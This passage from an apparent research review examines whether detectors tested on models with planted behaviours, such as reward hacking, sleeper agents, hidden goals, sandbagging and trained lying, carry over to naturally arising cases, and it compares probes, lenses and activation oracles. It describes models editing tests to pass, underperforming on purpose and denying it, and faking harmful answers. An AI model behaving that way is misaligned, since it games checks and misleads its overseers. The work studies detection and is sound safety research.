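The confound often arises when researchers label their examples. They can conveniently label everything written by a model trained to cheat as cheating, but some of its answers may be honest. Two studies illustrate this choice for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting how a task is marked, for example by deleting the test that a faulty program fails.

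In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) labelled examples by the model that wrote them. They trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour), one on examples of reward hacking and the other on general instructions. They then trained classifiers to identify which adapter was running from the activations. Both adapters answered the same prompts, so the classifiers could not use differences between prompts, but they could still use any trace of the two training sets.

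The researchers then tested the detector on adapters trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data. Its score generally rose with the share of reward-hacking examples. This would be expected whether the detector had learned to recognise reward hacking or traces from the training data.

A better test compares the detector's output with judgements of individual answers. Wilhelm and colleagues used GPT-4o's judgements and calculated the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that are hacks with the share of hacks that are flagged. The score was between 0.76 and 0.96 for the adapters trained with some reward-hacking data. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often each adapter produced hacks. For example, the detector scored 0.90 on a Falcon model with the adapter trained only on hacks, but a detector that flagged every answer would score the same if about 82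 per cent of the answers were hacks.

*HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by one Qwen model and labelled each attempt by what it did. A GPT-5.4 judge checked the finished files for signs of cheating, such as altered tests or answers written directly into the program. The researchers applied a simple rule to the attempts that had neither passed nor changed the tests. Because some problems are easier to cheat on, they then compared cheating and honest attempts at the same problem. The detector's average AUROC within a problem was 0.997.

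When all the examples come from one model, a detector cannot separate them by recognising which model produced them, but researchers still have to choose which examples to label as cheating. When Jiang and colleagues labelled only successful cheating as positive, the detectors learned to find it but often missed failed attempts. On problems where the model could edit the tests, their AUROCs for recognising any attempt to cheat ranged from 0.133 to 0.650. A value below 0.5 means that the detector usually rated honest work as more suspicious than cheating. When failed attempts were also labelled as cheating, the AUROCs ranged from 0.962 to 0.998.

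The near-perfect results may also apply mainly to one kind of cheating. In 98.2 per cent of the cheating attempts on those problems, the model had changed the tests. A detector could do very well by recognising edited tests, but might miss a model that cheats in a way the judge was not looking for.

Researchers can also use planted models without labelling all the models' output as bad. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* trained probes on simple pairs, such as a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. The probes predicted when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. Recognising fine-tuning would not help with this task, because the same fine-tuned model behaves well at other times. Planting may still have made the two states unusually easy to tell apart, which is the problem of salience again.

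Detectors can also become too specialised when planting is not involved. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog got models to lie in 12 kinds of situation, then fine-tuned the same models to say whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Larger models with no special training often did better when simply asked. A detector that has learned nothing about planting may therefore still perform much worse on naturally arising deception that differs from the deception used in training.

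## Does the same behaviour read differently when it is planted another way?

Researchers can run part of a commutability test without any naturally arising cases. They plant the same behaviour in several ways and adjust the models until all of them show it about equally often. That rate is one measurement procedure. The second is an interpretability method that tries to identify the hidden behaviour from a model's activations. If the rates match but the interpretability readings differ widely, the relationship between the two procedures depends on how the behaviour was planted, so the constructed models cannot all match the natural cases.

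If a constructed model counts as commutable when its reading is within *C* of the natural average, the readings of two commutable models can differ by at most 2*C*. Suppose *C* is 10 percentage points, and an interpretability method identifies the behaviour in 60 per cent of attempts on one model and 20 per cent on another. The 40-point difference exceeds the 20-point limit, so at least one of the models is non-commutable, though the comparison does not show which.

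Agreement between planting methods would be weaker evidence, because all the models could differ from natural cases in the same way, just as both cytomegalovirus standards differ from the virus in patients' blood.

AuditBench gave an early sign that the planting method matters. Its builders planted each of 14 behaviours in more than one way, and some versions were easier to interpret than others. But Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Organism Lottery* that the builders did not match how strongly the versions showed the behaviour. A model that misbehaves more often may be easier to catch however it was made, so they tried to rule out this explanation.

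### Three quirks and seven planting methods

Three harmless quirks were planted in two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, which have about a billion weights each. The first was a set of eight false beliefs about baking cakes, such as that butter should be used straight from the freezer. The second was a preference for Italian dishes when discussing food, and the third was a habit of mentioning submarines whenever military matters came up.

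Six of the seven planting methods add the quirk to a finished model. They use three kinds of training, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated text:

- **Transcripts.** The model imitates example conversations that show the quirk.
- **Invented documents.** The model trains on news articles, advertisements and other texts that express the quirk indirectly.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO).** The model sees two answers to the same prompt and learns to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Here the preferred answer shows the quirk.

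The seventh method is meant to be more realistic. OLMo's developers publish its training data, and its original training included a DPO stage. Szablewski and colleagues took the model from before that stage and repeated the stage with the quirk worked into less than 2.5 per cent of the roughly 378,000 pairs of answers. They wanted the data to look as if it had happened to favour the quirk from the start. For the submarine quirk, this integrated model trained on 385,283 pairs, whereas adding the quirk to the finished model by DPO took 368.

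To match the models, the researchers varied the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and the amount of training. They measured how often each model showed its quirk on 435 relevant prompts, and almost all models came within six percentage points of the integrated model with the same quirk. On unrelated prompts, the quirk appeared in 0.14 per cent of answers on average. A language model that read ordinary answers to unrelated prompts could rarely guess the quirk. It did better on the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so the researchers left document-trained submarine models out of the main comparison.

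A six-point margin allows a larger relative difference between models when a quirk is rare than when it is common. The OLMo models favoured Italian food in 9.2 to 14.5 per cent of their answers to food prompts, so the most affected model showed the quirk more than 1.5 times as often as the least affected. The OLMo submarine models in the main comparison were better matched in relative terms, at 75 to 81 per cent.

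The researchers trained 61 models, including repeats with the training data in a different order. They also trained 96 models, called students, by distillation, in which a student learns a quirk by imitating a teacher's answers. For most students, the teacher was one of the 61. Each student started from the other base model, because a student that shares its teacher's base model can pick up the teacher's traits through hidden signals in the data.

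### How widely the readings varied

Szablewski and colleagues used four interpretability methods: steering, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and an activation oracle. Minder and colleagues had also used the first two. The Jacobian lens is a version of the logit lens that corrects for differences in how a model's layers represent information. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary words.

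The oracle received the differences between the quirky model's activations and a reference model's on 20 prompts unrelated to the quirk. Another language model, which was not told the quirk, used the oracle's descriptions to guess what the training had added. A judge given the correct answer then marked the guess. The table gives the average share of correct guesses.

| Models | Accuracy with the activation oracle |
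|---|---|
| All trained models | 41.1% |
| Models with the quirk integrated into the original DPO stage | 10.8% |
| All students of trained models | 16.3% |
| Students of models trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Students of models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of finished models trained by DPO | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated models | 4.8% |

An evaluator would conclude that the oracle rarely works after testing it only on integrated models, but would expect it to succeed about four times in ten after testing it on a typical mixture of trained models. Integrated models were also one of the two hardest types to read with steering for almost every quirk and base model.

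Logit lens readings varied even among closely matched models. The next table shows the readings for five OLMo models with the submarine quirk. Each reading is the average probability that the lens gives to words related to the quirk when applied to activation differences at the last layer.

| Planting method | Military prompts answered with submarines | Logit-lens reading |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.034 |
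| Later DPO, with unrelated text | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| Later DPO, without unrelated text | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| Transcripts, with unrelated text | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| Transcripts, without unrelated text | 75.2% | 0.687 |

The highest reading is 20 times the lowest, although the model with the lowest reading mentions submarines slightly more often. With a criterion of 0.1, the readings of two commutable models could differ by at most 0.2. The reading for the model trained on transcripts alone is at least 0.479 higher than any other, so this model cannot be commutable if any of the others is. The other four readings are within 0.174 of each other, so those models could all be commutable.

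Evaluators cannot correct for this by learning which planting methods give high readings, because the ranking changed with the quirk, and sometimes with the base model and the source of the training data. The researchers made a second set of submarine models from entirely generated conversations instead of adapted existing conversations. These models showed the quirk about as often but were harder to read with every method, by amounts that varied widely.

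Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the results. When the researchers trained the OLMo cake models three times with the data in different orders, the readings varied much less across these runs than across planting methods. But nearly all the cake models were hard to read, which left little room for variation, and the researchers did not repeat this check on a quirk that was easier to read.

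The readings also depended on having a reference model to subtract. For the submarine model trained on transcripts alone, the logit-lens reading fell from 0.687 to 0.000012 when the researchers applied the lens to the model's own activations instead of their difference from the reference. Developers usually have earlier versions of their models, but when a behaviour arose during ordinary training, they may have no version that differs only in lacking that behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues note that many of the most advanced models have no natural reference of this kind. Without a reference, activation oracles were about equally accurate on every version of the Italian quirk, but with one, their results varied widely between versions. A set of constructed models may therefore give similar results under one procedure and different results under a closely related one.

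#### Why distillation makes quirks hard to read

A student distilled from a DPO-trained model was at least as hard to read as an integrated model, and producing it did not require repeating a whole training stage. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that quirks are often easy to read because the data used to plant them has an unnatural style. The student is trained only on its teacher's answers, which express the quirk in the teacher's ordinary style, so it does not pick up the unnatural style.

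If that explanation is right, some interpretability methods have partly been detecting the style of the planting data. The result does not show that the students resemble natural cases, because they too learned the quirk from a narrow set of conversations after their ordinary training. They are more useful as difficult tests, like the worst cases in *Three types of model organism*.

### Does mixing in unrelated text help?

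Minder and colleagues recommended mixing unrelated text into the planting data. They found that even one unrelated example for every ten about the planted topic made that topic harder to read. Szablewski and colleagues mixed in more, one unrelated example for every quirky one, but found no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons between OLMo models with the activation oracle, mixing clearly lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

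The results for the students were equally inconsistent. Mixing unrelated text into the students' training data lowered accuracy by 17.4 points for students of models trained on transcripts, but raised it by 9.8 points for students of models trained on documents. It had almost no effect on students of DPO-trained models.

Matching the behaviour rate may have hidden part of the effect. Unrelated text dilutes the quirk, so a mixed model may need more training, or larger adjustments, to show it as often. For cake baking, the mixed DPO model was trained on about 6,750 quirky pairs and the unmixed one on about 2,700. For Italian food, the unmixed DPO model was trained on 2,560 pairs and the mixed one on only 256, but at ten times the learning rate. The comparisons therefore measure the combined effect of adding unrelated text and restoring the behaviour to its previous strength, not the effect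 of the text alone. The researchers also discovered afterwards that about 36 per cent of the source for much of the unrelated text consisted of duplicates.

Another objection to mixing, from Wang and colleagues, is that a model can pick up the style of the added text. They planted biases in medical models and mixed in conversations from a collection used to train chat assistants, in which many answers use bullet points. When the medical models solved mathematics problems, 11.1 per cent of their written solutions used bullet-point lists, against 1.5 per cent of the base model's. Mixing made the models' reasoning easier to tell from the base model's in all six comparisons. Models trained only on the added conversations, without any medical material, showed a similar change.

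The medical models had almost none of the traces that mixing is supposed to remove. Even without mixing, at least 98.9 per cent of the words decoded from their activation differences were unrelated to the planted bias. The models that Minder and colleagues studied had much stronger traces. Mixing may help when traces are that strong, but it has a drawback, so a builder needs to measure the traces before deciding whether to use it.

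### Damage in released models

Mixing is one of several ways planting can change a model beyond the intended behaviour. Arcadia Alignment argued for more natural constructed models in an informal note on its first two or three weeks of exploratory work. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Arcadia found that many released models follow instructions less well and have less coherent preferences than the models they came from.

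Wang and colleagues applied their three criteria (behaviour, general ability and naturalness) to two released collections. They measured ability with MMLU and MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions whose answers a language model grades. To measure naturalness, they had a language model guess whether a piece of mathematical reasoning came from the constructed model or its base. They also counted how many of the words decoded from the activation differences revealed the planted behaviour.

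The first collection was Pando, which Zhong and colleagues released in 2026. Each Pando model follows a hidden rule about whether to recommend buying a car, such as saying yes only if the car dates from 2010 or earlier. Wang and colleagues examined 80 of these models, which had learned their rules from 100,000 examples answered only with "yes" or "no". The models' MT-Bench scores averaged 85.7 per cent of the base model's. The judge identified their reasoning about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. One model gave no reason when asked to explain its recommendation.

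The researchers then planted the same 80 rules with DPO, requiring each new model to follow its rule at least 95 per cent of the time, the standard Zhong and colleagues had used. The judge now identified the reasoning only about 55 per cent of the time, and much of the loss in conversational ability disappeared. So the damage came largely from the planting method rather than the hidden rule itself.

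Wang and colleagues tested 19 OLMo models from the second collection, by Szablewski and colleagues, and again found differences between models whose behaviour rates matched. Models trained on transcripts mixed with unrelated conversations had lost conversational ability. Cake models trained on documents had clear traces of the quirk in their activations, where 22 to 25 per cent of the decoded words were related to it. Matching the rate of a behaviour therefore leaves many other differences between models, any of which could affect a reading.

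### Staying close to the base model

In their medical experiments, Wang and colleagues planted three biases in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One made the model diagnose rheumatoid arthritis whenever the patient was a woman. Another made it choose aggressive treatment for young patients, and the third made it choose low doses for Asian patients. The researchers trained 603 versions with different methods and settings, and kept the 163 that showed the bias often enough when it was supposed to appear and rarely enough otherwise.

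Supervised fine-tuning harmed medical ability more than DPO did. Models with the age bias kept 74 per cent of the base model's accuracy on general medical questions when trained by supervised fine-tuning and 88 per cent when trained by DPO. The gap was about 10 points for the race bias and 17 for the gender bias.

The reason is unclear. DPO discourages a model from moving too far from its starting point, but when the researchers added a similar penalty to supervised fine-tuning, medical accuracy hardly changed. Their version of DPO also included a term from supervised fine-tuning that directly rewards the model for giving the preferred answer. Without this term, the average rate of the age bias fell from 63 to 17 per cent, and many models produced unusable text. Their result therefore supports a blend of the two methods more than DPO alone.

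They reduced the damage further by merging, which means averaging the weights of the trained model and its base:

*W*(merged) = (1 − *q*) × *W*(base) + *q* × *W*(trained)

If a weight is 1.0 in the base model and 1.5 after training, a *q* of 0.8 gives 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.4. In one model with the age bias, the bias appeared as often at a *q* of 0.8 as before merging. At 0.6 and below, it was too weak to count as planted. Medical accuracy rose from 82 to 97 per cent of the base model's as *q* fell over the whole range, but some of this gain came at settings where the bias was too weak.

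Merged models had the best average score on the researchers' measures for all three biases, though the improvement over ordinary DPO was small. For the gender bias, the average rose from 0.980 to 0.983, a difference within the margin of error.

### Are more realistic models easier or harder to read?

Szablewski and colleagues found that their most realistically trained models were often the hardest to read. Wang and colleagues found that, in the same collection of models, the logit lens gave higher readings on those closer to their base. These readings had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, 0.61 with conversational ability and 0.58 with natural-looking reasoning.

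Part of this correlation may come from differences between the quirks. The submarine models gave the highest logit-lens readings. Those made by adding the quirk to a finished model all needed less training than their cake-baking equivalents, so training probably damaged them less. The 19 models together could therefore show a correlation even if closeness to the base made no difference among models with the same quirk.

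The Pando experiment avoids this problem by comparing two versions of each rule. The logit lens improved most on the models whose abilities recovered most. Changes in the four measures of damage accounted for a quarter of the variation in this improvement, after the researchers controlled for the complexity of the rules. However, only one other tool of the nine tested showed a significant relationship, and it disappeared when the researchers left out a single model. The estimated effect of more natural reasoning on the quality of the readings was slightly negative and could have been zero.

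The medical models do not support a general rule either. Among those with the race bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more about the bias in models with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). Among those with the gender or age bias, it revealed less in models with better conversational ability (correlations of −0.40 and −0.49). The readings were related to how close a model was to the base model, but the direction of the relationship depended on the bias.

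Some of the variation also comes from the measurement. Wang and colleagues ran one tool five times on the same Pando model with a complicated rule. The rules the tool recovered correctly predicted between 47 and 87 per cent of the model's decisions. The researchers reduced this noise by repeating each test five times and dropping the highest and lowest results. An evaluator who ran each test once could mistake such variation for an effect of the planting method.

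#### Two kinds of side effect

The two findings are compatible if planting a quirk has side effects that work in opposite directions. Training data with an unnatural style may leave a strong trace that makes the quirk easier to read, so working the quirk into the original training could remove that trace and lower the reading. Damage to the model's abilities may make the quirk harder to read by blurring the information a tool needs, so repairing the model could raise the reading.

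This explanation fits the evidence, but neither group has tested it by varying the two side effects separately. If it is correct, evaluators cannot assume that a constructed model is always easier to read than a natural case. Even the direction of the error would depend on which side effect was stronger for a given model and tool.

The groups also sometimes measured different things. Szablewski and colleagues' main results depend on subtracting a reference model's activations. In the Pando and medical experiments, Wang and colleagues applied the lenses directly to the constructed model, on questions related to the planted rule or bias. A model could easily rank high on one procedure and low on the other.

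#### What each group means by realistic

Szablewski and colleagues judge realism by how a model acquired its quirk. For their integrated method, they assume that a natural behaviour comes from a small share of the data in one late stage of training. Natural behaviours could also come from pretraining or from flawed rewards in reinforcement learning, but they tried neither. They expect a quirk planted earlier in training to be even harder to detect. Their integrated models are still planted cases, because they altered the data to produce the quirk.

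Wang and colleagues judge realism by the finished model. They explicitly assume that a realistic constructed model would generally respond like its base model and have similar activations. This assumption is reasonable for general ability, since a company is unlikely to release a medical assistant that repeats itself or has lost much of its medical knowledge.

It is less secure for activations and style. Ordinary training can change a model in many ways while producing an unwanted behaviour, and there is no reason to expect the result to look like the earlier version. For example, a constructed model that stayed very close to its base would poorly imitate the broad changes in emergent misalignment. For a behaviour that develops during pretraining, it is unclear which model should count as the base.

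To test the assumption, researchers would need models in which a behaviour arose naturally, along with suitable earlier versions of those models. They could then check whether the natural cases score close to 1 on the same similarity measures. Until they do, merging guarantees only that a constructed model is closer to its base, not that it is closer to the natural cases.

### The behaviour matters too

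How visible a behaviour is depends on more than the planting method. Wang and colleagues trained all their medical models to give only an answer, and later prompted them to reason step by step. Models with the race bias used the patient's race in their written reasoning in 79 per cent of the biased answers examined. The figure was 44 per cent for the gender bias and 9 per cent for the age bias.

An auditing agent that could only question the models did best on the race bias and worst on the age bias. An interpretability tool improved its results on race but sometimes worsened them on age. On one model with the age bias, the agent scored about 3 out of 5 from ordinary answers and 1 out of 5 when it also saw steered ones. One of the steered answers mentioned lithium, which was not in the original case, and the agent then pursued an imaginary bias towards prescribing it.

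Evaluators would therefore have to test a planting method separately for each behaviour, as laboratories test a material for each protein. A method's success with quirks about cakes or submarines is weak evidence that it will work for sandbagging, which is more complicated. Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge that their models were probably too small for such behaviours.

### How to build better test models

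Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every interpretability method on models made in many different ways, and not treating a result from a single model as meaningful on its own. They want builders to make the compared models show the behaviour equally often and to report the rate. They also suggest including students of DPO-trained models, as difficult cases that take few resources to make, and integrated models where the original training data is available.

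Wang and colleagues recommend using DPO rather than supervised fine-tuning, then merging the resulting model with its base model. They advise against adding conversations without a separate reason, and want builders to report damage to general ability as well as success in planting the behaviour.

Builders can follow both sets of advice, because DPO and merging can reduce damage within a collection that still includes several planting methods. But a builder who chooses only the models closest to their base would narrow the range that Szablewski and colleagues want to preserve. If the natural cases lie outside that narrower range, evaluators could get very similar results from the remaining models and still reach the wrong conclusion.

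Builders could also make a model look realistic without making it more representative. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are only proxies for realism and that builders could over-optimise for them. If builders repeatedly adjust a model until its scores match its base model's, the scores become weaker evidence of anything the measures leave out.

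## Are constructed and emergent behaviours represented differently inside a model?

Two models can give the same false answer for different reasons. One may have learned it in fine-tuning as a fixed response, while the other may have the correct answer available but suppress it. Traces of fine-tuning and the planting method both affect probe and lens readings, but these effects do not show whether planted and unplanted behaviours work the same way internally.

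A brief search found no study that compares a planted behaviour with the same behaviour arising naturally in a similar model, so all the evidence is indirect. The most relevant study applied the same kinds of probe to models trained to hide a goal and to released models that make false statements about politics. Comparisons of instructed lies with trained ones are less direct, and comparisons between kinds of instructed lie are the least direct.

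### What "represented differently" can mean

At each layer, a model's activations for one token form a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. In the simplest sense, two behaviours have different representations if they shift this point in different directions. Researchers can estimate the direction for each behaviour:

*d* = average activations when the model deceives − average activations when it is honest

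They then measure the angle between the planted and natural directions. This comparison makes sense only if the models share a base model, because separately trained models organize their activations differently.

Different directions do not necessarily stop a probe from working. Suppose that honest and deceptive activations form two round clouds of equal spread, with centres three standard deviations apart. A linear probe reads only one direction. If that direction is at an angle *θ* to the line between the centres, then

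AUROC = Φ(3 cos *θ* / √2)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. The AUROC is 0.98 when the directions match, 0.86 at 60 degrees, 0.64 at 80 degrees and 0.5 at a right angle. A probe can therefore transfer fairly well between behaviours whose directions are far apart.

Researchers more often test transfer by training a probe on one kind of case and scoring it on another. The probe can fail for reasons other than the model representing the two kinds of case along different directions. All the scores may have shifted up or down together, which makes the old threshold useless but leaves the AUROC unchanged. The probe may have learned the topic of its training examples. Or, if the probe is meant to detect lies, the model may represent the false statement as true, in which case it isn't lying.

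Two behaviours can also depend on different components of the model. Researchers test this by switching off a component, or replacing its activations, and checking whether the behaviour changes. The results may not match a probe's, because different components can shift later activations in the same direction.

### Different lies need different probes

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested a common way to train deception probes. The model is told to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then reads the start of a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the". The statement stops before it becomes true or false, so the probe has to learn from the effect of the instruction.

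The researchers trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction, the facts, the layer and the tokens the probe reads. The choice of instruction explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5 per cent. The figures for Llama 3.3 70B were similar.

On ten sets of deceptive and honest answers, the probe trained with the default instruction had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best all-round probe on separate validation data reached 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each set raised the average to 0.797, but this estimate is optimistic because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. The biggest improvement was on lies told under pressure, where the default probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, and a probe trained with an instruction about pressure scored 0.697.

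Probes trained on examples from each set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the two kinds of answer, although these probes could also use any accidental differences within a set. The general probes scored low because they read the wrong direction for that set.

Natarajan and colleagues also generated a test set for each of 16 types of deception, such as bluffing and forgery. For eight types, the matching probe ranked among the top three, compared with about three types expected by chance. But many probes did well on several types, and six of them had strongly correlated scores (0.85 on average). The researchers conclude that a few directions probably cover many types of deception, but that no single direction covers them all.

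The study shows how much a probe's performance can vary between kinds of lie even when none of the lies are planted, but it does not compare planted deception with unplanted. If a probe detects a planted lie about the user's gender but fails to detect an unplanted lie told under pressure, the kind of lie alone could explain the difference.

### Dishonesty that nobody is known to have planted

Some released models respond to harmful requests with answers that look dangerous but do not work. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), for example, QwQ-32B describes how to synthesise two chemicals that do not exist. The researchers gave more than 80 models a choice between faking an answer, refusing and complying. Many tended to fake an answer, but the rate of faking varied widely, even within a family of models.

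The researchers found no apparent cause for the faking. Adding preference training to supervised fine-tuning did not significantly change the rate of faking, and neither did reasoning before answering. Models that lied more on a separate honesty test were no more likely to fake. The behaviour is therefore a plausible example of one that arises naturally, although the prompt described faking as an option and included an example.

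The researchers trained probes by the same method, using honest and deceptive instructions. Fake chemical recipes have no answer key to check the probes against, so the researchers told models to answer mathematics problems incorrectly. QwQ-32B sometimes ignored the instruction and answered correctly, and the probe reliably separated these answers from the deliberately wrong ones. The probe scored fake harmful answers similarly to the deliberately wrong mathematics answers.

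This suggests that the two kinds of dishonesty share at least part of a representation. But the check with known answers covers only instructed lies about mathematics, which leaves open whether those lies are commutable with fake recipes.

### Probes on models trained to lie

Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes of 2024 were an early success on a planted behaviour, but the experiment included no unplanted version of it for comparison.

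In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) looked for evidence that earlier constructed models believed the opposite of what they said, and found little in the seven families they examined. They therefore built 13 models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. For each behaviour, they wrote a prompt describing it, collected the original model's answers under that prompt, had another model edit the answers lightly, and fine-tuned the original model on the edited answers without the prompt.

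To check the models' beliefs, the researchers looked for them in the models' written reasoning and asked questions unlike those used in training. One model had learned to believe that every user is a woman and to deny holding that belief. It used the feminine "allée" when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender.

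The researchers compared detectors on these models and on the original models prompted to lie about general knowledge. The first detector in the table uses the recipe that Natarajan and colleagues tested. The second uses the model's activations as it answers a question about whether it has just lied, much as the sleeper-agent probes did. The third is based on patterns in the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.5.

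| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The researchers had set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1 per cent of answers to ordinary requests. The first detector still ranked a lie above an honest answer about three times in four, but its threshold had become almost useless. Part of the apparent collapse is therefore a shift in scores rather than a loss of the information the detector reads.

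A language model that read the reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. That figure is inflated because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

#### A stronger probe on the same models

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results on seven of these models. They trained their probes on 163,016 transcripts, most of them written by other models. In each, the transcript or common knowledge shows whether the last answer is false. Their most powerful probe is a small neural network that reads six layers and every token of the last exchange.

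They asked each model whether it had a particular hidden goal. Denying its own goal counted as a lie, and denying another model's goal counted as an honest answer. They then removed the model's reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's score for the answer "Yes" with its score for "No". For comparison, they calculated how strongly the model itself favoured admitting the lie over denying it, which the table calls self-report.

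| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Lies the probe caught at 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting a fictional company | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Protecting animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flattering certain researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Inventing citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promoting itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assuming the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
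| Assuming the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Failing at mathematics in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

The probe ranks most of the lies correctly, but at a strict threshold it misses at least half of them for seven of the eight behaviours. It also has no general advantage over self-report, as both had a median AUROC of 0.91.

In a direct comparison, with the reasoning left in, the new probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, against 0.75 for Cooney and colleagues' best probe. The two studies used different questions and training data as well as different probe designs. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained single-layer linear probes on their own data, the median ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 depending on the layer, so much of the gap came from the probe design.

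Probes trained on ordinary falsehoods transferred to most of the planted lies once they used more of the activations, so Cooney and colleagues' weak results are poor evidence that trained lies have their own representation. This transfer does not prove that the direction is the same, because both groups trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model. They tested whether the method of training probes transfers, which is a weaker claim than that one fixed probe does.

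### The mathematics sandbagger

The weakest result in the table is for the behaviour closest to the main subject of capability evaluation. One model had learned to answer mathematics questions wrongly in English but correctly in other languages, and to deny doing so. The probe's AUROC was 63 per cent, and it detected 13 of 282 lies at a false positive rate of 2 per cent.

Hollinsworth and colleagues speculate that the wording of the model's reasoning is responsible. Other models reasoned "I know the user is male", but this one wrote "I am indeed trained to underperform on math questions in English". They suggest that it therefore represents its behaviour as a fact about its training rather than as something it is doing or believes. If they are right, a small difference in the wording of the data used to plant a behaviour can change how the model represents it.

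A second method, an activation oracle, had a higher AUROC (80 per cent) on the same answers. But it also caught only 6 per cent of the lies at a false positive rate of 2 per cent.

The researchers then added a mathematics question before the one about the hidden goal and left the model's answer in the conversation. They kept only the cases in which a judge found that the model had underperformed. The probe's AUROC rose to 93 per cent, and they conclude that their probes can detect these denials in at least some settings.

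The change could have helped in two ways. Processing its own poor answer may have made the model represent itself as a sandbagger. But the poor answer also gave the probe new evidence, and the researchers had trained the probe on falsehoods that a reader can recognise from the transcript. The honest comparisons contained answers on other subjects, where this model does not underperform. The AUROC rose for all eight models, which fits either explanation.

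The model may also not have believed the accusation when asked about it in isolation, so its denial may not have been a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues consider this possible, although they kept only denials where the model's reasoning mentioned the goal. Cooney and colleagues warn that such reasoning may be unfaithful, because they trained the models on written reasoning as well as answers. Their sandbaggers did reason about underperforming on 94 per cent of unfamiliar mathematics questions, but that doesn't show how they reason when interviewed about it.

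A detector's results on this model would differ greatly depending on whether the conversation began with a mathematics question. To compare them with results on natural sandbagging, an evaluator would have to use the same kind of conversation for both.

### Political falsehoods in released models

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on false statements that no evaluator had planted. They asked five Qwen models and Kimi K3, a much larger model from another company, 90 politically sensitive questions from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026). Models developed in China often repeat the government's position on these questions.

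With the same follow-up question, all four types of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, which has two billion weights and where AUROCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.80. The probes therefore did at least as well on the released models as on the models with hidden goals.

If the developers trained the models to give the official answer, these are planted cases too, even though the question set has "natural" in its title. The test still goes beyond models with a small, recently added adapter, because these falsehoods came from the developers' own training.

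The labels are a more serious problem. The researchers discarded 81 to 92 per cent of the answers, keeping only those that a language model judged almost certainly false or almost certainly truthful. The remaining honest answers came from only 2 to 22 questions per model, so a probe might partly distinguish questions that usually produce propaganda from those that do not. The judge also assessed whether an answer was false, which does not show that the model believed otherwise.

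Subtracting the self-report AUROC from the probe's gives a rough commutability comparison from the published figures. For the planted models in the table, the difference ranges from −0.16 to +0.06. For political answers from the four larger Qwen models, the probes scored at least 0.98 and self-report at most 0.96, so the difference is at least +0.02 and could fall within the planted range or above it. Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because the two sets of models differ in size and version as well as in how they came to make false statements.

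### Topic, format and wording

A probe may fail on a new kind of lie because the subject, the form of the conversation or the wording has changed, which would explain the results so far more simply than a difference in representation. Natarajan and colleagues' default probe often flagged harmless fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, whose role called for protecting the company. A probe trained with an instruction about outright lying correctly did not flag that answer.

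The source of the text can matter too. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) trained probes on transcripts written to imitate a model, then used them on the model's own transcripts. The probes gave no information about the model's eventual choice in a dilemma before it began to reason, but they gave some once the reasoning was under way. The researchers attribute the initial failure to a difference in "texture" between the imitations and the real transcripts.

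Cooney and colleagues ran the most useful test of this explanation. They gave the original prompts describing the two gender secrets to models without the fine-tuning, so that the same behaviour came from an instruction instead of training. Two of their three detectors performed about as badly as on the trained models, with balanced accuracy near 0.5. The style of behaviour is enough to explain why these two detectors failed, so planting may play no part.

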